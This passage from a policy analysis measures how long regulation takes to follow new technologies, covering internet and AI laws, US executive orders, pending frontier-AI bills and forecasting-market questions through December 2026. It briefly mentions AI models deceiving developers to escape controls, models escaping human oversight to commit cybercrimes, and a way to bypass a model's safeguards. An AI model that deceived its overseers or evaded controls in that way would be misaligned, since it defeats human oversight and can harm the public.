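Courts can also narrow the shield without a new statute, and a list of statutes would miss both rulings and settlements. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *section 230*, a page of articles critical of such rulings, objects that the law was mainly valuable for getting weak cases dismissed early. Later that month Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026) reported that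 Meta, which owns Facebook, had proposed a large settlement of claims about harm from social media.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and applied it from May 2018. Organisations need a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and face fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for serious breaches. The GDPR replaced a directive of October 1995. A forecaster looking for Europe's first data protection law would therefore choose 1995 over 2016, which makes the lag from 1995 zero instead of 21 years. Both laws also cover data that never go online, so neither is strictly an internet law.

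The EU's Digital Services Act of October 2022 is a better candidate for a comprehensive law. Platforms must act on reports of illegal content and explain to users why they removed a post. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, and pay for independent audits. The Act protects services from liability for users' posts, as Section 230 does, but under the Act a service loses that protection if it knows about illegal material and leaves it up.

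Britain's Online Safety Act followed in October 2023. It requires services to reduce the risk from illegal content and to protect children from harmful material, and its first main duties took effect in March 2025. Parliament made Ofcom, the existing communications regulator, responsible for enforcing it, so Britain still has no dedicated regulator for the internet. Australia created one for children's online safety in 2015, 20 years after the American backbone closed.

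China was quicker than any of them to control the network itself. It connected fully to the internet in April 1994, and about 2 years later, on 1 February 1996, it issued rules that forced international traffic through state-run gateways. The rules came a week before the American Act.

| Response event | Where | Year | From ARPANET (1969) | From TCP/IP switch (1983) | From the web (1991) | From end of public backbone (1995) |
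|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Decency Act, Section 230 | United States | 1996 | 27 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Copyright and children's privacy laws | United States | 1998 | 29 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| GDPR adopted | European Union | 2016 | 47 | 33 | 25 | 21 |
| Digital Services Act | European Union | 2022 | 53 | 39 | 31 | 27 |
| Online Safety Act | Britain | 2023 | 54 | 40 | 32 | 28 |
| Comprehensive privacy or platform law | United States | none by December 2026 | more than 57 | more than 43 | more than 35 | more than 31 |

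Even the European dates can be disputed, because the Digital Services Act leaves privacy, copyright and most competition problems to other laws. If a comprehensive law has to cover all the internet's main uses and risks by itself, no country in the table has one. Perhaps none ever will, because people use the internet for almost everything.

### The missing American law

Congress has tried several times to pass a general privacy law. A House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but the full House never voted on it. A second attempt failed in 2024. House Republicans introduced a third bill, the SECURE Data Act, on 22 April 2026 (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, *SECURE Data Act analysis of the new federal privacy bill*). By September, Zweifel-Keegan described the chance of any such law passing that year as "vanishingly small" (quoted in Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely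 in 2026*).

Part of the obstacle to a federal privacy law is that states acted first. The law firm Wiley counted 21 comprehensive state privacy laws in April 2026 (*SECURE Data Act*, 2026). California passed the first in 2018, 23 years after 1995. Republicans want one national standard to replace these laws, while Democrats object to overriding the stronger ones. A lawyer interviewed by Quinlan partly blamed earlier failures on members of Congress from California and other states who defended their states' laws. With railways, by contrast, Congress acted in 1887, soon after the Supreme Court had stopped states from controlling long-distance rates.

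Bills on social media got further in 2026 but were also still pending in early December. In June, the House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The package left out a duty of care, a legal obligation on platforms to prevent certain harms to children. On 5 August, a Senate committee unanimously approved a rival bill that included the duty (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). A single senator then blocked an attempt to pass it without a formal vote. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that members of both chambers treated the duty of care as a red line.

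The annual defence bill was a third route to regulation. A proposed Senate amendment would create another narrow law, letting victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that had intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). The House version lacked this provision. Negotiators had not published a final text by 5 December (*The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption*, 2026).

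The United States is therefore a censored case for a comprehensive internet law. It is less clear that the law is overdue. Vermeer thinks the early internet may show private-sector leadership of a technology at its best, and Dickinson quotes a federal trade commissioner who credited the internet's benefits to "entrepreneurs' freedom to experiment". On that view, Congress decided in 1996 to hold back. The view fits the 1990s well but 2026 less well, because by then the House had passed a bill and the main dispute was over how much to demand of platforms.

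The rules that end a lag can also be repealed or struck down later. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission placed internet access providers under much the same law as telephone companies and barred them from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. It repealed these rules in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. A forecaster in 2016 would have recorded a completed lag of 20 years, counting from 1995, but one in December 2026 would find no such federal rules in force.

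### Is social media a separate technology?

Most of the recent laws and bills are about social media. If social media counts as a separate technology, measuring the delay in regulating it from 1969 or even 1995 overstates the delay, because governments could not have regulated Facebook before it existed.

It was reasonable to split radio into separate cases when its users changed, but the same test doesn't clearly show whether to separate social media from the rest of the internet. People had been posting messages to strangers on electronic bulletin boards since about 1980, but they were mostly hobbyists, and social media brought in billions of people, many of them children. A forecaster who does separate social media must also choose a starting event for it. Two candidates are the 1997 opening of SixDegrees, often called the first social network site, and Facebook's opening to anyone aged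 13 or over in September 2006.

| Response event | Where | Year | From SixDegrees (1997) | From Facebook's public opening (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | United States | 1996 | −1 | −10 |
| Network Enforcement Act | Germany | 2017 | 20 | 11 |
| Digital Services Act | European Union | 2022 | 25 | 16 |
| Online Safety Act | Britain | 2023 | 26 | 17 |
| Ban on accounts for under-16s | Australia | 2024 | 27 | 18 |
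| Comprehensive platform law | United States | none by December 2026 | more than 29 | more than 20 |

As with broadcasting, the negative lags arise because an older law already covered the new service. Section 230 covers any service that gives multiple users access to a server, so it applied to Facebook from its first day, much as the Radio Act of 1912 applied to KDKA. Germany's law is the earliest in the table that a legislature wrote for social networks. It gave large platforms 24 hours after a complaint to remove obviously illegal posts.

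As with radio, splitting the internet and social media into separate cases counts the internet twice in any median. In Europe, a single law, the Digital Services Act, ends both a 27-year lag for the internet and a 16-year lag for social media. In the United States, the lack of one platform law produces two censored cases, meaning lags that have not yet ended.

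## When did AI begin, and has its regulation already happened?

China issued rules for chatbots in 2023. That was 67 years after the start of AI if we date it from a 1956 research workshop, but less than nine months if we date it from the public release of ChatGPT. The United States is harder to classify. It has had a federal statute on AI since 2021, and in June 2026 the government forced a company to withdraw two models. But by early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of the most capable models.

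### Five places to start the count

In the summer of 1956, a small group of researchers met at Dartmouth College to study whether machines could reason and learn. John McCarthy and three colleagues had proposed the workshop a year earlier, and their proposal gave the field its name. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a working program that proved theorems in logic. This makes 1956 a fair match for 1804, when Trevithick ran his locomotive at an ironworks. But for decades afterwards AI did little that a legislature would have wanted to control, so a lag to regulation counted from 1956 mostly measures how long researchers took to make AI useful.

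AlexNet, an image-recognition program from the University of Toronto, won a computer-vision contest in autumn 2012. Its five best guesses missed the right label for about 15 per cent of the test images, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. AlexNet was a deep neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable connections, trained on ordinary graphics chips. Companies soon used the method to search photos, recognise speech and identify faces. A forecaster who thinks of AI as an industry has good reason to date its start to 2012.

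In June 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that relates all the words in a passage to one another at once. It made training on huge amounts of text practical, and the T in ChatGPT stands for it. The closest parallel is the publication of TCP/IP in 1974, which the public also didn't notice. The transformer's publication is a poor starting date for timing laws on facial recognition or credit scoring, because companies were already selling both without it.

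OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which let anyone with a browser give instructions to a capable model. The rule that separated broadcasting from ship radio favours this date, because it dates a technology from a change in who uses it. The date is the equivalent of 1830 for railways, 1920 for broadcasting and 1995 for the internet. The weakness of choosing 2022 is that AI already affected people who never chose to use it, since banks used it to score borrowers and social networks used it to choose posts. The European Commission had such systems in mind when it proposed its AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared.

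A forecaster worried mainly about future systems might start counting from the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's 2018 charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By that definition the count has not begun, so every existing law would have a negative lag, and the lag would become more negative with each year that passed without such a system. The forecaster would have to choose the definition in advance, since people who prefer a looser one may say that such a system already exists.

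### China, the European Union and South Korea

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public and exempt research and internal use. Providers must use lawful sources of training data, label artificial images and video, and exclude content the state prohibits. Providers whose services can sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

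According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, officials designed these reviews as a light check after release, but over time began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them, which turned registration into licensing. The institute offers this as a warning to Americans, so it has a reason to stress the severity of the system. If its account is right, the lag to licensing in China ends when officials changed their practice without changing the text of the rules, at some unknown date after August 2023.

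Government agencies, not the national legislature, issued the Chinese measures. The measures still bind companies nationwide, so they meet the definition of a first statute unless the forecaster requires a legislative vote. They may not be the earliest candidate, because China already required internet platforms to register their recommendation algorithms in 2022.

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties arrive in stages:

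- Since February 2025 it has banned a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment.
- Since August 2025 developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.
- Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those developers.
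- From December 2027 the main requirements will apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The last two dates come from the July 2026 amendment, which postponed requirements that the original Act had set for August 2026 and August 2027. The Act is the strongest candidate for a comprehensive law on AI anywhere. The lag from ChatGPT's release to the Act's entry into force is 2 years. Someone who thinks a comprehensive law must bind the main users of the technology would instead treat the EU as a censored case, and in July 2026 would have had to make the expected end date more than a year later.

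South Korea's framework law on AI shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it became law in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026, so its lag from ChatGPT is 2, 3 or 4 years, depending on which date counts. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as medical devices, and take safety measures for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A forecaster who dates regulation from the first credible threat of a penalty would therefore date it to 2027 at the earliest.

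### American states

Nevada's 2011 law on self-driving cars defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses "artificial intelligence", and also defined that term. The first American state law to regulate a use of AI by name may therefore predate AlexNet. The Nevada law had little to do with the models that legislators worry about now.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is a much closer fit. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers of frontier AI must publish and follow plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

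SB 53 does not let California stop a model's release. It drops the more ambitious approach of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that the state bills that followed SB 1047 emphasized transparency more and liability less. In 2025 New York passed a law similar to SB 53, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law. AEI, a conservative think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

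State laws can't count as first statutes, but these AI laws matter in practice for the same reason the early state railway commissions did. The leading American developers are mostly Californian companies, and they can hardly write a separate safety plan for each state. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. Rhode Island's 1839 railway board had no comparable influence outside the state.

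### What Congress has passed

The earliest federal candidate is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, according to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. It is specifically about AI and came almost two years before ChatGPT. But it organises federal research and gives AI companies no new duties, so it fails the same test that Section 230 failed in 1996.

The Take It Down Act of May 2025 passes that test, although its duties fall on people who use AI and on websites, not on developers. The act made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up the 48-hour removal process. The criminal ban came 3 years after ChatGPT, and the platforms' duty came 4 years after it.

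The same law also counts as internet regulation, because it covers real photographs. It is better evidence of how quickly Congress responds to a specific, widely condemned harm than of how quickly it regulates a technology.

### Orders from the executive branch

American presidents have moved faster than Congress, but their successors have reversed them. President Biden's October 2023 order used emergency powers from a 1950 law to have the Commerce Department require developers to report on their largest training runs and their safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Someone doing this calculation in 2024 could have entered a completed lag of 1 year.

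Trump signed his own order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It told officials to devise a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered", meaning capable enough to need special attention. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners. The order described the arrangement as voluntary and said that nothing in that section authorised a compulsory licence for new models.

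Ten days later, on 12 June, the government issued Anthropic a binding export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they worked for the company in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish its evidence.

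The law firm Mayer Brown examined the legal basis for the Commerce Department's directive in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on regulations about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. It treated letting a foreigner use a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

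On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it revoked the whole directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The directive lasted 18 days. It was binding, applied to named AI models, and removed a product from the market, which is more than most first statutes do. But it was an order to one company under an older law, so it does not count as a statute.

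Since then the White House has mostly worked through agreements. On 29 September it announced a further executive order and an accord with leading companies. The vice president said the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A task force called the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) adopted its charter in October (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

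The task force announced its first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have a committee of independent directors review compliance by the same date. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Hiring an auditor on time would therefore not end the lag under any of the definitions used here.

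### Does a new model need the government's approval?

American developers appear to need the government's agreement before they release their most capable models widely, although no statute requires it. The best evidence comes from the weeks after the directive. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said that officials had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad release. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) concluded that both OpenAI and Anthropic had obtained the government's agreement before wide release, after negotiating with agencies that sometimes disagreed with each other.

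Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the programme "voluntary" in name only. It argues that OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's models, so the company could not treat a request as optional. The centre is a left-leaning group that opposes the administration, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which makes a similar case, is by the same author. But the description has wider support, including from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a newsletter article that welcomes stronger regulation. It says that a licensing bill now before the Senate would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

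The directive contradicted the policy of voluntary cooperation but not the legal text of the June order. The order said only that its own section on frontier models created no licence, which left the Commerce Department free to rely on export law. The centre therefore slightly overstates the conflict when it says that the directive flatly contradicted the order.

The rule itself is much harder to identify. The White House finished its testing framework in August but did not release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, and still had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers or on what grounds officials may refuse. No company has publicly tested what happens if it says no. If a court held that remote access is not an export, the government's main known threat would be much weaker.

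When measuring the lag between a technology's arrival and its regulation, treating AI consistently with earlier cases matters more than whether the 2026 approvals are called regulation. A forecaster who counted the Massachusetts railway commission as a regulator, though it was mostly advisory, has good reason to count the approvals, which gives a lag of 4 years from ChatGPT. A forecaster who excluded the NIH guidelines on genetic engineering because they lacked the force of law should exclude the approvals too.

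The United States also lacks a clear dedicated regulator for AI. The Commerce Department has a centre for AI standards, CAISSI, but its testing is officially voluntary. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A forecaster who dates the regulation of nuclear power to 1975, because the earlier agency was not independent, would be unlikely to count CAISSI as the start of AI regulation.

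### The bills before Congress

Three proposals would replace these informal arrangements with law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests the models | Main power |
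|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version of a July bill | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original bill on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). They did so seven weeks after the release of a 269-page discussion draft, a pace that the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* considered fast for Congress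 on any subject. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the original bill would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. Trahan's revised bill dropped that provision, and Obernolte had not formally joined it by early December.

Even the definitions in these drafts have changed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the discussion draft with the state laws. Under the draft, an event could count as a critical safety incident without causing actual harm. The draft also left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, which the state laws include. A forecaster who recorded only "federal incident-reporting law" would miss that difference.

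The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the president signed the bill on the first day of the new Congress in January 2027, its main duties would begin in July 2028. Counted from ChatGPT's release, the lag would be 5 years to the statute and 6 to most of its duties.

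An approval requirement also depends on having enough reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a similar blueprint, warns that checks before release bind only as far as the agency's staff and tools allow. All three proposals deal with advanced models, so passing any of them would not satisfy a forecaster who expects a comprehensive law to cover hiring and lending software as well.

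### Was AI regulated from the beginning?

Dickinson would rely on general law and would regard most of this search for AI statutes as irrelevant: "Fraud is still fraud. Harm is still harm." On this view, AI's regulatory lag is zero because existing law already applies to it. Judges extend general principles case by case, once they know the facts. A legislature that writes special rules has to guess how a technology will develop, and large companies are well placed to influence those rules. He cites a Mississippi law that required social networks to check users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the major platforms, stopped operating in the state rather than comply.

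Courts applied old law to AI quickly. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 under an ordinary rule against baseless filings, because they had submitted court decisions that ChatGPT invented. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about fares. The June 2026 executive order likewise directs prosecutors to prioritize using existing fraud and hacking laws, including a 1986 hacking statute, against criminals who use AI.

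The usual reply is that such law acts only after harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's death fifteen months earlier. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations asked for binding government standards and independent examination of models before deployment (ARI, 2026). They pointed to models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes.

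Dickinson's side has a good answer for ordinary harms, because the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) set out when lawsuits work better than safety rules. Lawsuits have the advantage when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, as AI developers probably do. Safety rules have the advantage when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to be able to sue it. A misled airline passenger can sue and collect, but the victims of a catastrophe might face a bankrupt company, and people harmed by an anonymous hacker may never learn which model the hacker used.

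Existing statutes can also restrict AI before it causes harm. American drug and device law requires approval before sale, and the Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI under it. The June directive against Anthropic also came before any publicly documented damage, under a statute that was not about AI. But in both cases officials controlled products in advance, which is very different from the gradual work of judges that Dickinson defends, so neither case shows that the general law of injury and contract is enough.

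Counting general law as regulation also removes the comparison that the forecast relies on. Negligence law applied to railways from their first day, and fraud law applied to radio companies. If AI's lag is zero for that reason, so is every other technology's, and the historical record can't help anyone predict when new rules will arrive. A lag of zero is defensible if it means that AI has never been outside the law, but it doesn't help a company that wants to know when its duties will change.

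### Starting events against responses

The grid below uses the year each law was enacted or each rule took effect, except in the row on the EU's high-risk requirements, which uses the year they apply. "Unfinished" marks a response that had not happened by early December 2026, and is shown with the minimum lag so far. The last column assumes that no system yet counts as general intelligence, so it can give only an upper limit on the lag for existing laws. Moving the start from Dartmouth to ChatGPT shortens the lag for every completed AI-specific measure by 66 years, but unfinished responses remain unfinished whichever starting event is used.

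| Response event | Where | Year | From Dartmouth (1956) | From AlexNet (2012) | From the transformer (2017) | From ChatGPT (2022) | From general intelligence (not begun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General law | Most countries | already in place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-driving car law | Nevada | 2011 | 55 | −1 | −6 | −11 | −15 or lower |
| National AI Initiative Act | United States | 2021 | 65 | 9 | 4 | −1 | −5 or lower |
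| Generative AI measures | China | 2023 | 67 | 11 | 6 | 1 | −3 or lower |
| AI Act in force | European Union | 2024 | 68 | 12 | 7 | 2 | −2 or lower |
| Framework law on AI | South Korea | 2025 | 69 | 13 | 8 | 3 | −1 or lower |
| Take It Down Act | United States | 2025 | 69 | 13 | 8 | 3 | −1 or lower |
| SB 53 | California | 2025 | 69 | 13 | 8 | 3 | −1 or lower |
| Export-control directive, later revoked | United States | 2026 | 70 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 0 or lower |
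| AI Act's high-risk requirements apply | European Union | due 2027–28 | unfinished, more than 70 | unfinished, more than 14 | unfinished, more than 9 | unfinished, more than 4 | unfinished |
| Federal safety statute for frontier AI | United States | none | unfinished, more than 70 | unfinished, more than 14 | unfinished, more than 9 | unfinished, more than 4 | unfinished |
| Independent dedicated regulator | United States | none | unfinished, more than 70 | unfinished, more than 14 | unfinished, more than 9 | unfinished, more than 4 | unfinished |

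## How does the wording of a question change the forecast?

People who forecast AI regulation for points or money also have to choose a response event and write it down in advance. Every question on a forecasting site has resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether the answer is yes or no. On one site in February 2026, the forecast chance of new American controls on AI by about the end of 2027 ranged from 16 to 83 per cent, depending on which control the question named.

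The forecasts come from several sites. On Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20 per cent. Manifold works the same way but uses play money. Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative combine the probabilities their users submit, with no trading.

### Why the Take It Down Act did not count

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* covered federal laws enacted before 1 January 2026. To count, a law had to mention AI explicitly, target it specifically and create binding requirements, such as safety standards or banned uses. Executive orders, agency rules under existing law, research funding, and general privacy or cybersecurity laws did not count. The final crowd forecast was 1 per cent, and no qualifying law passed.

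Congress did pass the Take It Down Act that year, but RAND ruled that it did not meet the criteria. In the background to its question, written after both chambers had passed the bill, RAND reasoned that the Act concerns the publication of AI-generated content and does not directly regulate AI systems or their development. One could argue that the Act does meet the criteria, because its ban on publishing intimate AI fakes restricts a use of AI.

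A contract offered by the broker Robinhood covered only laws that regulate large language models. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* explains that the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, did not count, but that a ban on creating such images with a language model would have. Two laws against the same abuse could therefore have resolved the contract differently. By these criteria, the United States still had no AI statute at the end of 2025.

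In early December 2025 the Robinhood contract cost 1 cent, and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reported a crowd forecast of 1 per cent. With less than a month left, the difference in wording hardly mattered. Polymarket's version for that year also resolved No, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*. So did Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, even though an executive order intended to stop companies publishing dangerous models would have been enough for a Yes.

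Forecasts with distant deadlines leave more room for disagreement, but differences in deadline also make the effect of wording harder to isolate. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) showed a 35 per cent chance that a law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. It also showed a 5 per cent chance of a federal bill on AI regulation before 2026. The first question covers more kinds of government act, but it also allows three more years, so the 30-point gap can't be attributed to wording alone.

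A fairer comparison is Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025), which stood at 10 per cent that same month. Its deadline, the start of 2028, is only about a year earlier than the safety-checks question's, so most of the 25-point difference is probably because a veto is a much stronger power than a mandatory check.

### What the 2026 questions would accept

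Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21 per cent in late July 2026, with 820 forecasters. Manifold's question of the same name uses the same criteria and resolves according to the Metaculus result. For either to resolve yes, a law or order made in 2026 must put at least one new safety requirement on a private company that develops or deploys AI. The requirement must apply because of a model's general capability, not because of a particular application, audience or type of content.

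Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* counts only a bill signed into law that forbids the creation or release of specific AI systems, limits how developers train them, bans certain uses of them, or requires human oversight. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* reproduces Kalshi's rules, which are similar but cover only products that use large language models. Those rules leave out human oversight and add certain restrictions on international trade in such products.

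Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* requires a statute or a final agency rule that sets mandatory requirements for models about as dangerous as Anthropic's Mythos 5. It explicitly excludes the June directive against Anthropic.

The table applies these criteria to four measures that the government might take. It includes RAND's wording for comparison, although that deadline has passed.

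| Possible measure | RAND | Metaculus | Polymarket | Kalshi | Manifold, Mythos-class models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order requiring safety tests of the most capable models | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Statute requiring developers of those models to report safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Statute banning companion chatbots for children | Yes | No | Probably yes | Probably yes | No |
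| Statute restricting exports of language models | Probably yes | Arguable | Probably not | Yes | Only if it targets such models |

No question here is stricter than all the others for every law. If Congress copied California's SB 53, which requires safety plans and incident reports, the Metaculus question would resolve Yes, but both real-money markets would probably resolve No. If Congress instead banned companion chatbots for children, the Metaculus question would probably resolve No and both markets Yes.

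Traders can miss details in a question's wording. In May 2026 an automated trader on Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question raised its estimate from 12 to 45 per cent. One reason was that a Senate committee had unanimously approved the GUARD Act, a bill on chatbot disclosures and age checks. Such a law would probably not count, because it targets an application (chatbots) and an audience (children). The trader's second, sounder reason was that the White House was considering an order to vet new models before release.

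According to The Memo's *Public access delays to intelligence & the Claude Fable 5 ban* (2026), the order of 2 June made vetting voluntary, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 without it seven days later. The Metaculus question was still open in late July, and the site listed "Watered down EO" among the factors lowering the odds. The directive of 12 June was binding but was neither a law nor an executive order.

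### When similar wording gives different odds

Polymarket's and Kalshi's questions have similar criteria and almost the same deadline, so their prices should be close. On 3 June 2026, ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* showed Polymarket at 9 per cent, and its *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* showed Kalshi at 17 per cent, a gap of 8 points. About six days later, Octagon AI had Kalshi at 26 per cent. Comparing that figure with Polymarket's 3 June price would give a gap of 17 points, but the two prices are from different days.

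Even an 8-point difference is too small to attribute to wording. Under the same rules, Polymarket's price fell 19 points, from 28 per cent in mid-May to 9 per cent on 3 June, while its total trading volume rose by just over $1,200, to about $99,400. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* records a 7-point fall in a single day in May, when traders exchanged about $151. One or two small bets could have caused that fall, though Orrery's automatic commentary suggested that traders might be reacting to new information.

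Trading on Kalshi was even thinner, with $31 exchanged in the 24 hours before the June reading. According to Octagon AI, a Yes contract cost 32 cents and a No contract 73 cents. Buying No at 73 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 27, so the quotes were consistent with any probability from 27 to 32 per cent. The last trade had been at 26 cents, just below that range.

News may explain part of Polymarket's fall, since the voluntary order of 2 June suggested that the White House did not want binding rules. But the same news should have lowered Kalshi's price too, and Kalshi was back at 26 per cent a week later.

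The Manifold question on Mythos-class models shows the same pattern. In mid-June it stood at 35 per cent, above Kalshi's recent 26 per cent, although it required rules for one narrow group of models. It accepted agency rules as well as statutes, which could justify a higher figure. But an automated trader estimated the chance of a statute at about 3 per cent and of any qualifying measure at 15 to 18 per cent. Only seven people or bots had traded, and the directive against Anthropic was just days old.

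### Different wording on the same day

To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher needs forecasts from the same site, on the same day and with similar deadlines. The Manifold page for the 2025 question also listed the odds on related questions as they stood in February 2026.

| What the United States would have to do | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of AI incidents | By 2028 | 83% |
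| Require testing and evaluation of frontier models | By 2028 | 82% |
| Require a licence to develop frontier models | By 2028 | 49% |
| Set up a clear framework for developers' liability | By 2028 | 39% |
| Regulate AI through a body modelled on the Food and Drug Administration | End of 2027 | 16% |
| Make an AI safety statute or executive order | End of 2026 | 23% |

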